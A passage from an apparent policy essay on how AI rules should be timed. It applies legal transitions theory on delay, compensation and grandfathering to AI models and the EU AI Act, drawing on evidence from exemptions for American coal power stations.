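The formula works only if the doubling time stays constant throughout the lead time, and there are reasons to expect it to change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't check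 much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

When the pace changes partway through a lead time, adding up the doublings gives the total growth. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months for six months and every 1.8 months for the next six, it doubles five times in a year and grows 32-fold, compared with about 10-fold at a steady 3.6 months. If the doubling time instead lengthened to seven months halfway through, the horizon would grow just under sixfold over the year. Progress could slow like this if, for example, training methods that rely on checkable answers stopped yielding much improvement.

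Even people close to the measurements have struggled to predict the pace. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by an author who works at METR, describes a forecast made when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours. The author's median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, the author decided that 24 was far too low. The November figure of 27 hours, on harder tasks, is fairly close to the original guess.

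### Risks that task length doesn't measure

Longer time horizons can create risks, most clearly in hacking. But they don't make a hiring tool more biased, and some of the worst uses of AI, such as turning a photo of someone into a fake nude, involve very short tasks.

The use of systems that make such images had spread since the AI Act's adoption, and the EU banned these systems through the Omnibus. The EU describes an "urgent need" for an explicit ban in the recitals, but the ban began to apply more than thirty months after the Act's adoption. Other laws, including criminal law, already covered some of this conduct, so victims had some protection in the meantime.

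The ban covers systems intended to produce these images and systems that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. It applies only to realistic depictions, and providers may still develop models technically capable of generating them.

Legislators can prepare better for steady growth than for a new use. Under the recitals, safeguards against these images are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse. Providers will therefore have to improve their filters as better ones become available, without any new law. But such wording helps only once a use is on the list of bans. The EU reviews that list periodically, and adding to it still takes an amendment.

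### Reasoning models and agents under the AI Act

Legislators settled the AI Act's text before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and before agents were in wide use. The Act's basic definitions still cover both. An AI system can have "varying levels of autonomy", which includes agents, and the large language models behind reasoning models and agents are general-purpose models.

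The thresholds fit less well. As adopted, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the model's provider then has stricter duties. Reasoning models get some of their ability from the computing they do while answering, which this threshold doesn't count. A model could therefore stay below the threshold and still outperform older models above it. The Commission can deal with this without a new law by changing the threshold or designating a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its autonomy and the tools it can use. The gap matters mainly if the Commission is slow to use those powers.

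Agents are harder to classify because the Act's high-risk category depends largely on what a provider intends its system for. An agent sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk, but a general assistant that an employer could use for the same job isn't necessarily. Under the Act, someone who changes a system's intended purpose to a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. A small business that asks an assistant to rank CVs could therefore take on those duties without realising it, while knowing far less about the underlying model than the company that built it.

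The Omnibus also changes who supervises agents. Under its recitals, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group develops both the model and the system. That would usually include an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model. If a start-up builds a similar agent on the same model, a national authority would normally supervise it.

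## What does legal transitions theory say about delaying a rule?

Most legal transitions theorists think a government should apply a good new rule immediately, even if people who invested under the old one lose money. Hasen (2010) disagrees with this view in *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance*, but describes it as the consensus in the field. The field is a branch of law and economics that grew out of American debates about tax reform. Its scholars treat a delay as a form of transition relief, which is anything that softens the loss a legal change causes. Other forms are compensation, grandfathering and applying only part of a rule.

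Legal transitions theorists were mostly thinking about tax breaks, factories and land. Their argument against delay also applies fairly well to harmful AI products. They said much less about delays because nobody has written the technical standards yet.

### How a forward-looking rule affects past investments

American tax writers used to distinguish sharply between retroactive rules, which apply to what people have already done, and prospective rules, which apply only to what they do later. They thought retroactive rules were unfair, and that Congress should usually protect people who had invested because of a tax break. In *Legal Transitions*, Graetz (1977) argued that this distinction was largely arbitrary, because a prospective rule can also change what an earlier investment is worth.

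The standard example is the American tax exemption for interest on state and local government bonds. Suppose someone buys a thirty-year bond because the exemption will save them $100 a year, and Congress repeals the exemption after one year. A retroactive repeal would cost the buyer all $3,000 of the savings, and a prospective one would cost $2,900. In *Transition Policy*, Kaplow (2003) calls the protected first year "a modest detail" to an investor.

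A rule that applies only from next year can still destroy much of the value of an AI model that a company spent heavily to train last year. Making a rule prospective therefore doesn't settle how much the government should soften the loss.

People who want relief from a new law often argue that they relied on the old one. Graetz (1985), in *Retroactivity Revisited*, calls this argument circular. Investors expect protection largely because Congress has usually given it, so the expectation can't show that Congress should keep giving it. Graetz thinks the size of the loss is a better guide, partly because very large losses can stop legislators from passing a good reform.

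Fisch (1997), in *Retroactivity and Legal Change*, gives reliance more weight where the law is settled, because people depend on settled law most, and finds retroactive rules easier to justify where the law is in flux. Kaplow replies that it is hard to say which laws are settled. Reform also tends to become more likely for some time before it happens, so a law may no longer be settled by the time it changes. AI firms have a weak reliance claim on either view, because few can have thought that AI law was settled. Colorado, for example, replaced its 2024 AI Act before the act took effect.

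### Why expected relief encourages harmful investment

Kaplow's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) extended the argument from tax to legal change in general by comparing legal change with other risks. An investor can lose money because a river floods, customers lose interest or the government bans a product, and the loss feels the same whatever caused it. Governments don't usually compensate businesses for losing customers, and economists think this is good because the risk discourages people from building things that may soon be worthless.

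When the government takes over part of a loss, people have less reason to avoid it. For example, if they expect flood relief to pay for half of any damage, they ignore that half when deciding what to build, and they build too much on the flood plain. Relief has this effect because it comes without a premium. Private insurers avoid it, as long as they can see what their customers are building, by charging more for a bigger building in a riskier place.

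Kaplow applies the same reasoning to products that may turn out to be harmful. Suppose a factory costs $100 million and would earn $60 million a year for two years. There is a 50% chance that the government will discover after the first year that the product is harmful, and ban it. Ignoring interest, the company's expected earnings are:

- $90 million without relief (60 + 0.5 × 60), so it doesn't build;
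- $120 million if the government would compensate it fully for the lost year (60 + 60), so it builds.

The factory is no more useful in the second case. Taxpayers provide the extra $30 million, on average, and in return they get a factory that wasn't worth building. Partial relief can have the same effect, since relief that covers more than a third of the lost earnings makes the factory profitable.

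A delay works like compensation here. If the company expects any ban to start six months after adoption, it expects to earn another $30 million if one is adopted. Its expected earnings rise to $105 million, so it builds.

All of this depends on what the company expects when it decides whether to build. An unexpected delay announced after the factory is finished can't change that decision. But Kaplow points out that governments can't rely on surprise for long. If a government keeps promising strict deadlines and then extending them, firms will learn to plan for the extension.

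Hasen objects that this theory treats legal change as a fact about nature or the market, when laws are conventions that people make and can choose to apply differently. The objection is reasonable against the idea that nobody owes investors an explanation, but weaker against the factory example, where the company's calculation is the same whether a legislature or a river forces the factory to close.

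In *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity, and the Benefits of Government Precommitment*, Logue (1996) makes a narrower objection, about tax breaks meant to encourage a particular investment. If investors think the government may cancel the tax break without protecting them, they'll demand a bigger one. If they put the chance of losing it at p, it has to be 1/(1 − p) times as large. At a 20% chance, a $100 credit has to become $125. Logue calls the extra cost a default premium and thinks governments should avoid it by committing in advance to exempt existing investments from any repeal.

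Kaplow responds that a government can sign a contract when it wants to bind itself. A statute is more like a contract that allows early termination, and people know that legislatures amend statutes. Logue's argument also has limited application to AI regulation, because most AI rules restrict harm rather than invite investment. It fits best where a government has asked firms to do something. For example, if the Commission encouraged providers to follow its code of practice and then abandoned the code a year later, providers would be slower to sign the next one.

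### When a rule should apply to the past

In the factory example, the ban gives the company no reason to care about harm in the first year. Suppose the product, if harmful, does $80 million of harm to other people each year, and the factory now costs only $80 million to build. The company expects to earn $90 million even without relief, so it builds the factory.

If the product was harmful from the start, that is a bad outcome. A 50% chance of $80 million of harm in the first year is an average harm of $40 million. Including this harm, the factory leaves society $30 million worse off on average (90 − 80 − 40).

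Kaplow concludes that the best rule in such a case may be explicitly retroactive. A company that expects to pay for the first year's harm if it's discovered later won't build the factory. It will also have a reason to investigate the product before the government does.

Applying a rule retroactively is a mistake if circumstances have changed. Kaplow's example is a product that interferes with a newly invented electronic technology. The product did no harm before the technology existed, so the factory that made it was worth building, and the prospect of a retroactive charge would have discouraged that investment for no good reason. It is enough to ban the product from the time it begins to cause harm.

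AI can cause both kinds of harm. If a hiring tool unfairly ranks women lower than men, it has probably done so since it was first used, even if no one checked. A language model that was fairly safe at release may become dangerous only when people connect it to new tools. Delaying a rule does more damage in the first case, because the harm continues throughout the lead time. In the second case, the delay does no damage until the harm begins, but a legislature that sets the rule's effective date years ahead can't know when that will be.

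Logue recounts that Levmore, another legal scholar, argued in 1993 that governments could sometimes use retroactive taxes just to raise money. People can't change what they have already done, so an unexpected tax on it doesn't distort their behaviour. Kaplow warns that a government that does this once may lose investors' trust. It is useful for firms to fear losing dangerous products, but if they fear losing everything they own, they'll also invest less in useful things.

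Adler (2003), in *Legal Transitions: Some Welfarist Remarks*, questions whether even someone who cares only about people's total well-being should favor retroactivity. Adler imagines a planner who controls a regulator and can choose whether to fine firms for conduct before a new rule. With retroactive fines, some people pay money they would otherwise have kept, and others avoid injuries because firms were more careful. Adler doesn't know whether the outcomes of the two policies can be ranked. If they can't, concern for total well-being gives the planner no reason to prefer either policy.

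Many people would also prefer to live without retroactive punishment. If well-being consists in having one's preferences satisfied, as many economists assume, that preference counts against retroactivity. It may not count if well-being requires some objective improvement in a person's life. Adler notes the irony that the economists' usual view is the less helpful one for Kaplow.

Adler's doubts matter most in close cases. Adler accepts that some outcomes are easy to rank, such as one person's headaches against thousands of early deaths. A fine for an AI company seems easy to rank against a catastrophe, but harder against a modest reduction in unfair loan decisions.

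### How delay compares with other relief

Governments sometimes give relief even when it is inefficient, because a reform wouldn't pass without it. Kaplow therefore also compares forms of relief that are worth the same amount to existing firms, and ranks them by how much harm they allow. For a harmful product, compensation is best, grandfathering is next, and delay and partial application are worst.

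The table shows four ways to give the factory's owner $30 million after the government discovers the harm. The factory would have earned $60 million in its second year while causing $80 million of harm.

| Relief | Existing factory | Harm from existing factory | New factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Closes immediately | None | Banned |
| Grandfathering for six months | Runs for six months | $40 million | Banned |
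| Six-month delay for everyone | Runs for six months | $40 million | Allowed for six months |
| Ban on half of output for a year | Runs at half capacity | $40 million | Allowed at half capacity |

Compensation costs taxpayers $30 million, but the factory's owner gains the same amount, and nobody suffers the $40 million of harm. Grandfathering lets the harm continue, though only from existing factories. A delay or a half-strength ban can also allow new factories to open.

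Governments rarely pay compensation, except when they take someone's property. One reason is that they would have to work out each firm's loss, which a delay doesn't require. Paying AI companies to withdraw harmful products would probably also be very unpopular. So legislators usually choose among the forms of relief that Kaplow ranks lower.

Graetz prefers delay or a phase-in to grandfathering, which seems to contradict this ranking, but Graetz and Kaplow are mostly comparing different things. Graetz was considering exemptions that last as long as the investment, which can postpone much of a reform's benefit for decades, complicate the law and reward aggressive tax planning. A delay of a year or two gives much less relief than such an exemption. Kaplow's comparison holds the amount of relief constant, so the alternative to a two-year delay would be a two-year exemption for existing products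 only. Shavell (2008), in *Optimal Legal Change*, defends a separate argument for exempting long-lasting safety equipment.

Applying most of a rule now is often better than applying all of it later. Kaplow takes this point from the economist George Zodrow. The argument relies on diminishing returns. As a rule gets stricter, each further step usually adds less benefit and more cost. At the best level of strictness, the last step's benefit is about equal to its cost, so leaving it out loses very little.

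Suppose that applying a share s of a rule gives a net benefit of 2s − s², so the full rule gives 1. Applying 90% of the rule gives 0.99, a loss of 1%. A delay that gives existing investors the same 10% protection loses roughly 10% of the rule's total net benefit, because society gets none of that benefit during the delay. Applying half the rule loses 25%, compared with 50% for a delay that gives the same protection.

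Partial application loses its advantage over delay if returns don't diminish. In the factory example, each unit of output does the same harm, so banning half the output leaves half the harm. Zodrow's point also assumes that the full rule is about as strict as it should be. It applies more readily to a duty to test AI models, where the most informative tests could come first, than to a ban on fake nude images, where it is hard to see what 90% of the ban would be. Kaplow places a phase-in, which combines delay and partial application, between the two.

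A delay that applies to everyone gives firms a reason to invest sooner, while the old rules still apply. Kaplow notes that this can be a particularly large problem if whatever firms finish before the new rules apply stays exempt afterwards. The AI Act combines a delay with this kind of exemption for many high-risk systems. When the EU postponed the duties for uses such as hiring, it gave providers sixteen more months to release systems that would qualify for the exemption. The theory predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, which depends on how easily firms can bring their plans forward.

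Delaying a rule also reduces the gains of firms that prepared for it early. Kaplow gives the example of a new subsidy for research against terrorism. If the government pays only firms that start the research after the subsidy is announced, firms that saw the threat coming and started earlier get nothing, and fewer firms will act early next time. Similarly, an AI company that has already built good safeguards would gain an advantage when its competitors had to build them too, and each postponement delays that advantage.

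### If the government chooses badly

Kaplow's argument against transition relief assumes that the new rule is good. If a government bans a useful product, fear of the ban discourages people from making it, so delay helps. A thoroughly bad rule would ideally be delayed forever.

Kaplow answers that the argument still works on average, though less strongly, if governments are right more often than wrong. He adds that a government that could tell which of its rules were bad enough to delay could simply not adopt them.

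The second answer is less convincing for AI, because it leaves out what a government may learn after adopting a rule. By July 2026 EU legislators knew that the standards for high-risk systems were late, which they could not have known when they adopted the AI Act two years earlier. A lead time lets legislators correct a rule before it does damage. But they can also correct a rule that already applies, so this is a reason for some delay mainly where mistakes would be hard to undo.

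Relief also affects lobbying. Ramseyer and Nakazato's *Tax Transitions and the Protection Racket* (1989) challenged several of Graetz's and Kaplow's assumptions. According to Kaplow, they argue that interest groups would spend less on fighting repeals if the law guaranteed relief in advance. Kaplow replies that the guarantee would also make special favours more valuable, so groups would lobby harder to get them.

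AI laws have no such guarantee. Legislators decide on each delay separately, which Kaplow thinks invites expensive lobbying. The companies that asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the AI Act had reason to try because the date was negotiable.

Delay can also win over opponents of a good reform. But this relief goes to politically influential firms, which may not have the largest losses and can use their influence to weaken the rule itself. Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, observe that scholars had largely neglected the question of which institution should decide on relief. The choice can matter a good deal. Colorado's attorney general, for example, probably can't extend a date that the legislature set by statute.

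### Can AI firms predict the rules?

Kaplow assumes, as a simplification, that firms know the government's transition policy in advance and that the government sticks to it. AI firms have much less certainty. A developer that studied the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act couldn't have prepared for the duties on general-purpose models, which legislators added later.

Firms can prepare for a rule without predicting its exact text. A developer that keeps good records of its training data and tests its models for dangerous abilities will be better prepared for almost any AI law. Kaplow's argument depends mostly on whether the developer expects to lose money if its product turns out to be harmful. Developers are well placed to act on that expectation because they often know more than regulators about their products' hidden dangers.

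Firms are probably least able to anticipate rules about risks that nobody has identified yet. They should find it much easier to anticipate rules about familiar risks such as discrimination in hiring, where employers already know roughly what a regulator will object to. Long delays are therefore harder to justify for familiar risks if the aim is to protect firms from an unexpected loss.

### Can they insure against a new rule?

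Kaplow expected private markets to handle the risk of legal change. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, found that insurers mostly don't cover this risk, with a few exceptions such as policies against expropriation by foreign governments. Ordinary liability insurance also covers some changes in liability law, but it doesn't pay for new precautions.

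The main reason may be that a new law affects all the insurer's customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells $1 billion of cover against a legal change that has a 1% chance of happening. If it happens, every customer claims, so the insurer needs the whole $1 billion in reserve. If it instead insures 40,000 cars worth $25,000 each against theft, also with a 1% risk, the total cover is the same. But thefts are largely independent, so $12 million in reserve is almost certain to be enough. If holding reserves costs 4% a year, the insurer has to charge five times its expected losses for the legal cover, and only about 1.05 times for the cars. Shavell doesn't think this explains everything, because large reinsurers should be able to spread some of the risk.

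Shavell argues that without insurance, a new standard should be somewhat weaker than it would be if firms didn't mind risk. The reasoning resembles Zodrow's. Relaxing the standard slightly from its ideal level does society almost no harm, but it reduces a risk that firms can't get rid of. Shavell also mentions delay and grandfathering as ways that governments soften legal change in practice.

This argument is weak for the largest AI developers. As Kaplow emphasises, a big company with many shareholders can almost ignore this kind of risk, because each shareholder can also hold other investments. The founder of a start-up with one product can't spread the risk so easily. Shavell's argument therefore supports lighter or later duties for small firms more than a long lead time for everyone. New York's framework duty covers only large developers, which need this protection least.

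### Would they bear the harm?

A ban without relief takes away a company's future profits, but those profits may be much smaller than the harm. In the factory example, the company loses $60 million in the second year, while the harm is $80 million a year. The gap could be far larger for an AI model that helps someone attack a power grid. Even if the law made the developer pay for all the harm, the developer couldn't pay more than it owned.

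The expectation of a future rule is therefore a poor substitute for the rule itself when the possible harm is catastrophic. This strengthens Kaplow's case against delay, because the deterrence that the expectation fails to provide has to come from duties that apply before anything goes wrong.

Other laws can provide some protection before a new rule takes effect. Courts usually apply their decisions to past conduct, as Logue explains, so a company that sells a defective AI product now may have to pay for it under a legal interpretation that doesn't exist yet. Delaying a rule does less damage where people can already sue, as they can for hiring discrimination in many places, than where the harm would be hard to trace to one developer.

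### What a delay is worth to an AI developer

Kaplow notes that the amount of relief in a delay depends on how much longer the old investment will last. If an asset earns money evenly over its remaining life, a delay protects this share of its value:

share protected = length of delay / remaining life

A delay that looks moderate can amount to a complete exemption for short-lived AI products. A two-year delay protects 7% of the value of an investment with 29 years left, but all the value of a model that will be obsolete in two years. The EU's sixteen-month postponement would protect two-thirds of the value of a system with two years left, and all the value of one with a year left.

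The short lives of AI models also make relief less necessary. An AI developer can often build its next model to meet the new rule, whereas a power station's owner can't replace the station every two years. Under Graetz's test, which is based on the size of the loss, frontier developers have a fairly weak claim to years of protection for their existing models. Businesses that use AI may have a better claim if they have built long-lasting systems around one supplier's product.

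The stronger reason for long lead times is that firms and regulators need time to prepare, and the theory hardly deals with this. Kaplow acknowledges that the 2003 analysis largely ignores implementation problems. If a manufacturer needs a certificate and no assessor exists to issue it, expecting a strict deadline won't help the manufacturer comply. The people causing the delay may also have little to lose from it. A standards body that finishes two years late has no factory to lose, so the incentive at the centre of Kaplow's argument doesn't apply to it.

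## When is it sensible to exempt what already exists?

An exemption for existing products makes sense when changing them would cost more than the extra harm the change would prevent. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, makes this argument about safety equipment that lasts for years, such as scrubbers that remove pollution from factory smoke. The argument fits some of an AI developer's work, mainly the work done during training, but developers have to repeat most of their other safety work for as long as a model is in use. The best evidence on how such exemptions turn out comes from American coal-fired power stations, many of which stayed open much longer than legislators expected.

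### What a new device adds to an old one

Suppose a new scrubber costs $100,000 and prevents $380,000 of harm. A firm building a factory should install it, because the benefit exceeds the cost by $280,000. Another firm already has an older scrubber that still works and prevents $300,000 of harm. If this firm switches, it pays $100,000 to prevent another $80,000 of harm, so it should keep what it has.

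Shavell's model has two periods. In the first, nobody is sure how harmful an activity is or what safety equipment will be available later. By the second, regulators have found out, and new firms have entered the industry. Regulators should hold every new firm to the standard that suits the new facts. They should exempt an existing firm if:

cost of switching > harm the new device prevents − harm the old device prevents

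The cost of switching can differ from the price of the device. Removing the old scrubber and halting production raise the cost, while selling the old scrubber and avoiding its maintenance lower it. If the old scrubber needs $30,000 of repairs, switching costs only $70,000 more than keeping it, and the exemption no longer makes sense.

The same can happen if the pollution turns out to be worse than regulators thought. If it does 30% more damage, the new scrubber prevents $494,000 of harm and the old one $390,000. The $104,000 difference justifies a replacement.

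Shavell also finds that the first standard should be stricter than the expected harm in the first period alone would justify, because the equipment may stay in use during the second period. A legislature that plans to exempt today's products from later rules should therefore set stricter requirements for them now.

The case for an exemption is much weaker if the existing factory has no scrubber. Installing one would prevent the full $380,000 of harm, as it would in a new factory. An exemption makes sense only if fitting the scrubber to an old building adds more than $280,000 to the cost. Most existing AI systems are closer to this factory, because no AI-specific rule applied when developers built them. Some developers added good safeguards voluntarily, so a new rule would achieve less for their systems. For other systems, only the cost of retrofitting can justify an exemption.

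### Precautions that don't last

Shavell's argument covers only durable precautions, which keep reducing risk after a firm has paid for them. Inspecting a tank of toxic waste for leaks isn't durable, because a firm that inspected its tank three times a week last year still has to pay in full for this year's inspections. If regulators decide that tanks need five inspections a week, those inspections cost an old firm as much as a new one, so there is no reason to exempt the old firm. Shavell knows of no exemption for behaviour that people can easily change, such as how fast they drive.

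Many precautions are partly durable. An airline that teaches its mechanics a new way to overhaul an engine benefits each time they use it. Firms that pay to set up reporting to regulators can use the same procedures for years.

### Why liability makes exemptions unnecessary

Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. The firm with the older scrubber would keep it even without an exemption, because paying for another $80,000 of harm is cheaper than spending $100,000 to prevent it. A firm without a scrubber would have good reason to buy one. Each firm makes the comparison using its own costs, which it usually knows better than a regulator does. Exempting existing firms from part of their liability would only give them less reason to be careful.

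This is Shavell's main disagreement with Kaplow and others who argue against transition relief. Shavell accepts their criticisms of exemptions under strict liability, and probably under taxes, which often work in a similar way. But most regulation sets standards, and Shavell argues that a well-designed exemption doesn't weaken a new standard, because regulators grant it only where switching isn't worth the cost. Shavell also argues that the exemption doesn't make firms careless beforehand, because the old standard already required them to install particular equipment.

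The last point is much weaker for AI. Developers have mostly chosen their own safeguards, and a developer that expects an exemption has less reason to choose good ones. Shavell acknowledges that exemptions can affect behaviour that regulators don't control. Exemptions can also attract firms into a harmful activity early, so that the firms qualify. Firms that meet a standard don't pay for the harm they still cause, so they already tend to do too much of the activity. Shavell therefore thinks regulators should exempt less than the simple comparison suggests.

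Regulators also have to estimate switching costs, which differ between firms. If they exempt everyone because switching is expensive on average, firms that could have switched cheaply keep their old equipment too. Exempting only the firms with high costs avoids this, but someone then has to check each firm's claim.

### Which AI safeguards are durable?

The table applies Shavell's distinction to a model already in use, assuming the developer runs it on its own computers.

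| Safeguard | What a new rule would require for the existing model | Case for an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Records of training data | Reconstructing where the data came from | Fairly strong if the records are missing |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Usually, training the model again | Strong, unless the model is very dangerous |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Running the new tests | Weak |
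| Monitoring for misuse | Changing software outside the model | Weak |
| Incident reports | Changing a procedure | Weak |
| Limits on who can use the model | Checking or restricting accounts | Weak |

If a new rule requires developers to leave material about making pathogens out of their training data, they can comply cheaply for their next model, but complying for an existing model could mean repeating a very expensive training run. Blocking dangerous requests may provide much of the same protection, in which case retraining would add little. This supports exempting existing models from retraining, but only if their developers block such requests.

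Developers pay for monitoring every month, and better monitoring costs about as much for an old model as for a new one. Incident reporting requires some upfront work, since the developer has to train staff and set up a procedure, but it will need both for its next model anyway, so exempting the old model saves very little.

If legislators exempt existing models, they should therefore exempt them only from particular duties. A developer with incomplete training records for an existing model may have a good case for being excused from producing them, but this doesn't justify excusing the developer from reporting future incidents.

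Models that anyone can download are harder to regulate because the developer can't monitor how people use their copies or cut off their access. Requiring developers to do this would achieve nothing for those copies, but regulators could still require it of companies that run the model for customers.

The benefit of changing an old model can also grow after its release, as people connect it to new tools or find new harmful uses for it. In the scrubber example, the exemption stops making sense once harm rises by just over 25%. The benefit can also shrink as most users move to newer models. But people who want to do harm may prefer an old model because its safeguards are weaker, so a fall in total use alone doesn't show that the model is safe to ignore.

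### The exemption for old power stations

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 limited sulphur dioxide from new power stations but left existing ones to the states. Congress tightened the rules for new plants in 1977. Large new coal boilers then had to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide their fuel would otherwise produce. In practice, this required a scrubber. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million, plus $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run.

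Legislators expected the older plants to close after about 30 years, but more than 40% of the coal boilers operating in 1977 were still operating in 2018, according to Bialek and colleagues. Many never got a scrubber to remove sulphur dioxide. In 2004, at least 45% of the capacity of large coal-fired units had none, according to the National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006). Some of these plants reduced their emissions by burning low-sulphur coal. At the rest, a scrubber would have had close to its full benefit, so whether the exemption was sensible depended on the cost of retrofitting one.

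*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) explains why an exemption can keep old plants open. Owners usually close a plant when maintaining it costs more than it earns. Strict rules make new plants more expensive, so companies build fewer of them. With less competition, the old plants earn more, so they are worth repairing for longer.

Researchers have found this effect in several periods. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, studied 44 private electricity companies from 1969 to 1983 and estimated that regulation raised the average age of their equipment by 3.29 years, or about 25%. Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025), in *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, compared exempt and non-exempt boilers while accounting for state pollution rules. They estimated that the exemption reduced a boiler's chance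 of closing in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which suggests a drop from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates stayed constant, 72% of exempt boilers would still be running after twenty years, against 44% without the exemption.

Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, probably partly because scrubbers are expensive to operate. Earlier research by Stanton (1993), as described by Stavins, found that companies used their older plants more and their new, cleaner ones less when demand was low. Businesses could similarly send more of their work to an exempt AI model if safeguards made its replacement slower or more expensive.

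### Did the exemption increase pollution?

Exempting existing plants probably led to more pollution than applying the same rules to every plant would have. The evidence that rules with this exemption led to more pollution than no rules at all is much weaker.

Nelson and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of older equipment on emissions. Stavins suggests this is because the fuel efficiency of new coal plants had stopped improving in the 1970s, so old plants may not have been much dirtier than new ones. The scrubber requirement also came fairly late in the period Nelson and colleagues studied. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues studied later years and estimated that the extra sulphur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion in damage a year. Their 2022 draft had estimated up to $65 billion for 1998, so the dollar figure is far less certain than the effect on closures.

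*Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel, 2010) simulates what would have happened under different rules. In the model, owners choose each year whether to replace a boiler and with what kind, and whether to add a scrubber or buy cleaner coal. Heutel fitted the model to American data from 1985 to 1995. In 1985, 87% of the boilers, including those burning oil and gas, were exempt from the federal standards.

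Ending the exemption that year would have cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 60% by 1995, according to the simulation. Owners would have replaced 350 more boilers in the first year, mostly with ones that didn't burn coal. When Heutel ruled out fuel changes in the simulation, owners added scrubbers instead, and emissions still fell by about 55%.

The result depends heavily on how the model represents the law. Heutel treated the rules as a charge on emissions per unit of fuel, which is close to how the standards worked. When the charge in the model applied to a boiler's total emissions instead, ending the exemption cut pollution by only about 5%, because owners could run old boilers less rather than replace them.

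Heutel also tested what happens if the exemption stays but the rules for new plants become 10% stricter. Owners replaced fewer boilers, as Stavins's theory predicts, but emissions still fell by about 10% over ten years. Building fewer new boilers didn't make the air dirtier because those boilers would have burned coal.

None of this shows how much exemption would have been best. Heutel estimated emissions but didn't weigh the benefit of cleaner air against the cost of replacing hundreds of boilers. Shavell thinks some exemption was reasonable but should have ended, because old plants become more expensive to maintain while pollution controls improve. He notes that many critics, including Nash and Revesz (2007), have made similar points. A permanent exemption makes more sense for a house that stands 30 feet from the road when a new rule requires 50, because moving the house will always be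 expensive and the benefit will probably always be small.

Congress later adopted a policy that needed no exemption, a system of tradeable sulphur dioxide permits that was phased in from 1995 and covered power stations of any age. Like strict liability, this let each owner decide whether cleaning up an old plant was worth the cost. It works because inspectors can measure sulphur dioxide emissions. Nobody has a comparable measure of the harm from an AI model, so AI regulators are more likely to need standards and to have to decide whether to grant exemptions.

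### How similar are AI models to power stations?

Stavins expects exemptions to do the most harm when products last a long time and newer versions are much cleaner. AI models meet the second condition but don't last long.

Evidence from cars suggests that exempting existing products does less damage when they have a short life. Stavins describes a study by Gruenspecht (1982) of strict American emission standards that applied only to new cars. Sales of new cars fell by 2% to 5% over five years, and people kept their old ones longer. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% over the first four years. But as old cars wore out, the standards began to reduce emissions, and the forecast for 1990 was 4.5% less carbon monoxide than without them.

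Most AI models become obsolete faster than cars, so an exemption for them should usually matter for less time. But software doesn't wear out, so rising repair bills won't force a company to retire an old model. A bank that has built its loan system around one model may keep it for years, particularly if replacing it would mean losing an exemption. If safeguards improve quickly, the bank's system will also fall further behind new ones every year. An end date for the exemption is therefore most useful for systems like the bank's, and it imposes little burden for models that customers would have abandoned anyway.

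### When repairs become a new plant

Old power stations could lose their exemption if their owners made a "major modification". This rule was meant to stop owners from rebuilding them piece by piece. It also makes some economic sense, because a factory that has already shut down for building work can install new equipment more cheaply. In one of Shavell's examples, a device costs $22,000, plus $8,000 to fit, and prevents an extra $27,000 of harm. The total cost of $30,000 is more than the harm prevented, so an exemption is justified. If a renovation cuts the fitting cost to $1,000, the total falls to $23,000, and the firm should install the device.

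Regulators can't easily see what it would cost a firm to fit a scrubber, so they may look at how much the firm spends on renovation, which is a poor guide. A firm could lose its exemption by building an expensive staff canteen, even though the canteen doesn't make a scrubber easier to install. Other firms will limit useful projects to keep their spending just below the threshold.

The American rules led to decades of argument over the difference between a major modification and routine maintenance, as Bushnell and Wolfram (2006) describe in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*. In 1999 the government sued seven electricity companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work going back 15 to 20 years. The companies said the work was routine maintenance. The next year Detroit Edison proposed replacing worn turbine blades with more efficient ones, and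 a regional official of the Environmental Protection Agency ruled that this would end the plant's exemption. The company eventually agreed to limit the plant's output so it could do the work. In 2003 the agency decided that projects costing up to 20% of a set replacement value would count as routine, but a court struck down that rule in 2006.

Industry groups said that strict enforcement stopped them from making their plants more efficient. Bushnell and Wolfram tested this by comparing exempt plants with similar ones that already had scrubbers, and so had much less to lose. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (2012), the published version, found that stricter enforcement reduced investment at the vulnerable plants but had no clear effect on other inputs or on emissions. An earlier draft found no loss of fuel efficiency.

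Shavell criticises a different part of the test, the rule that a modification generally ended the exemption only if it increased pollution. A large renovation could be a cheap opportunity to install a scrubber even if it left pollution unchanged.

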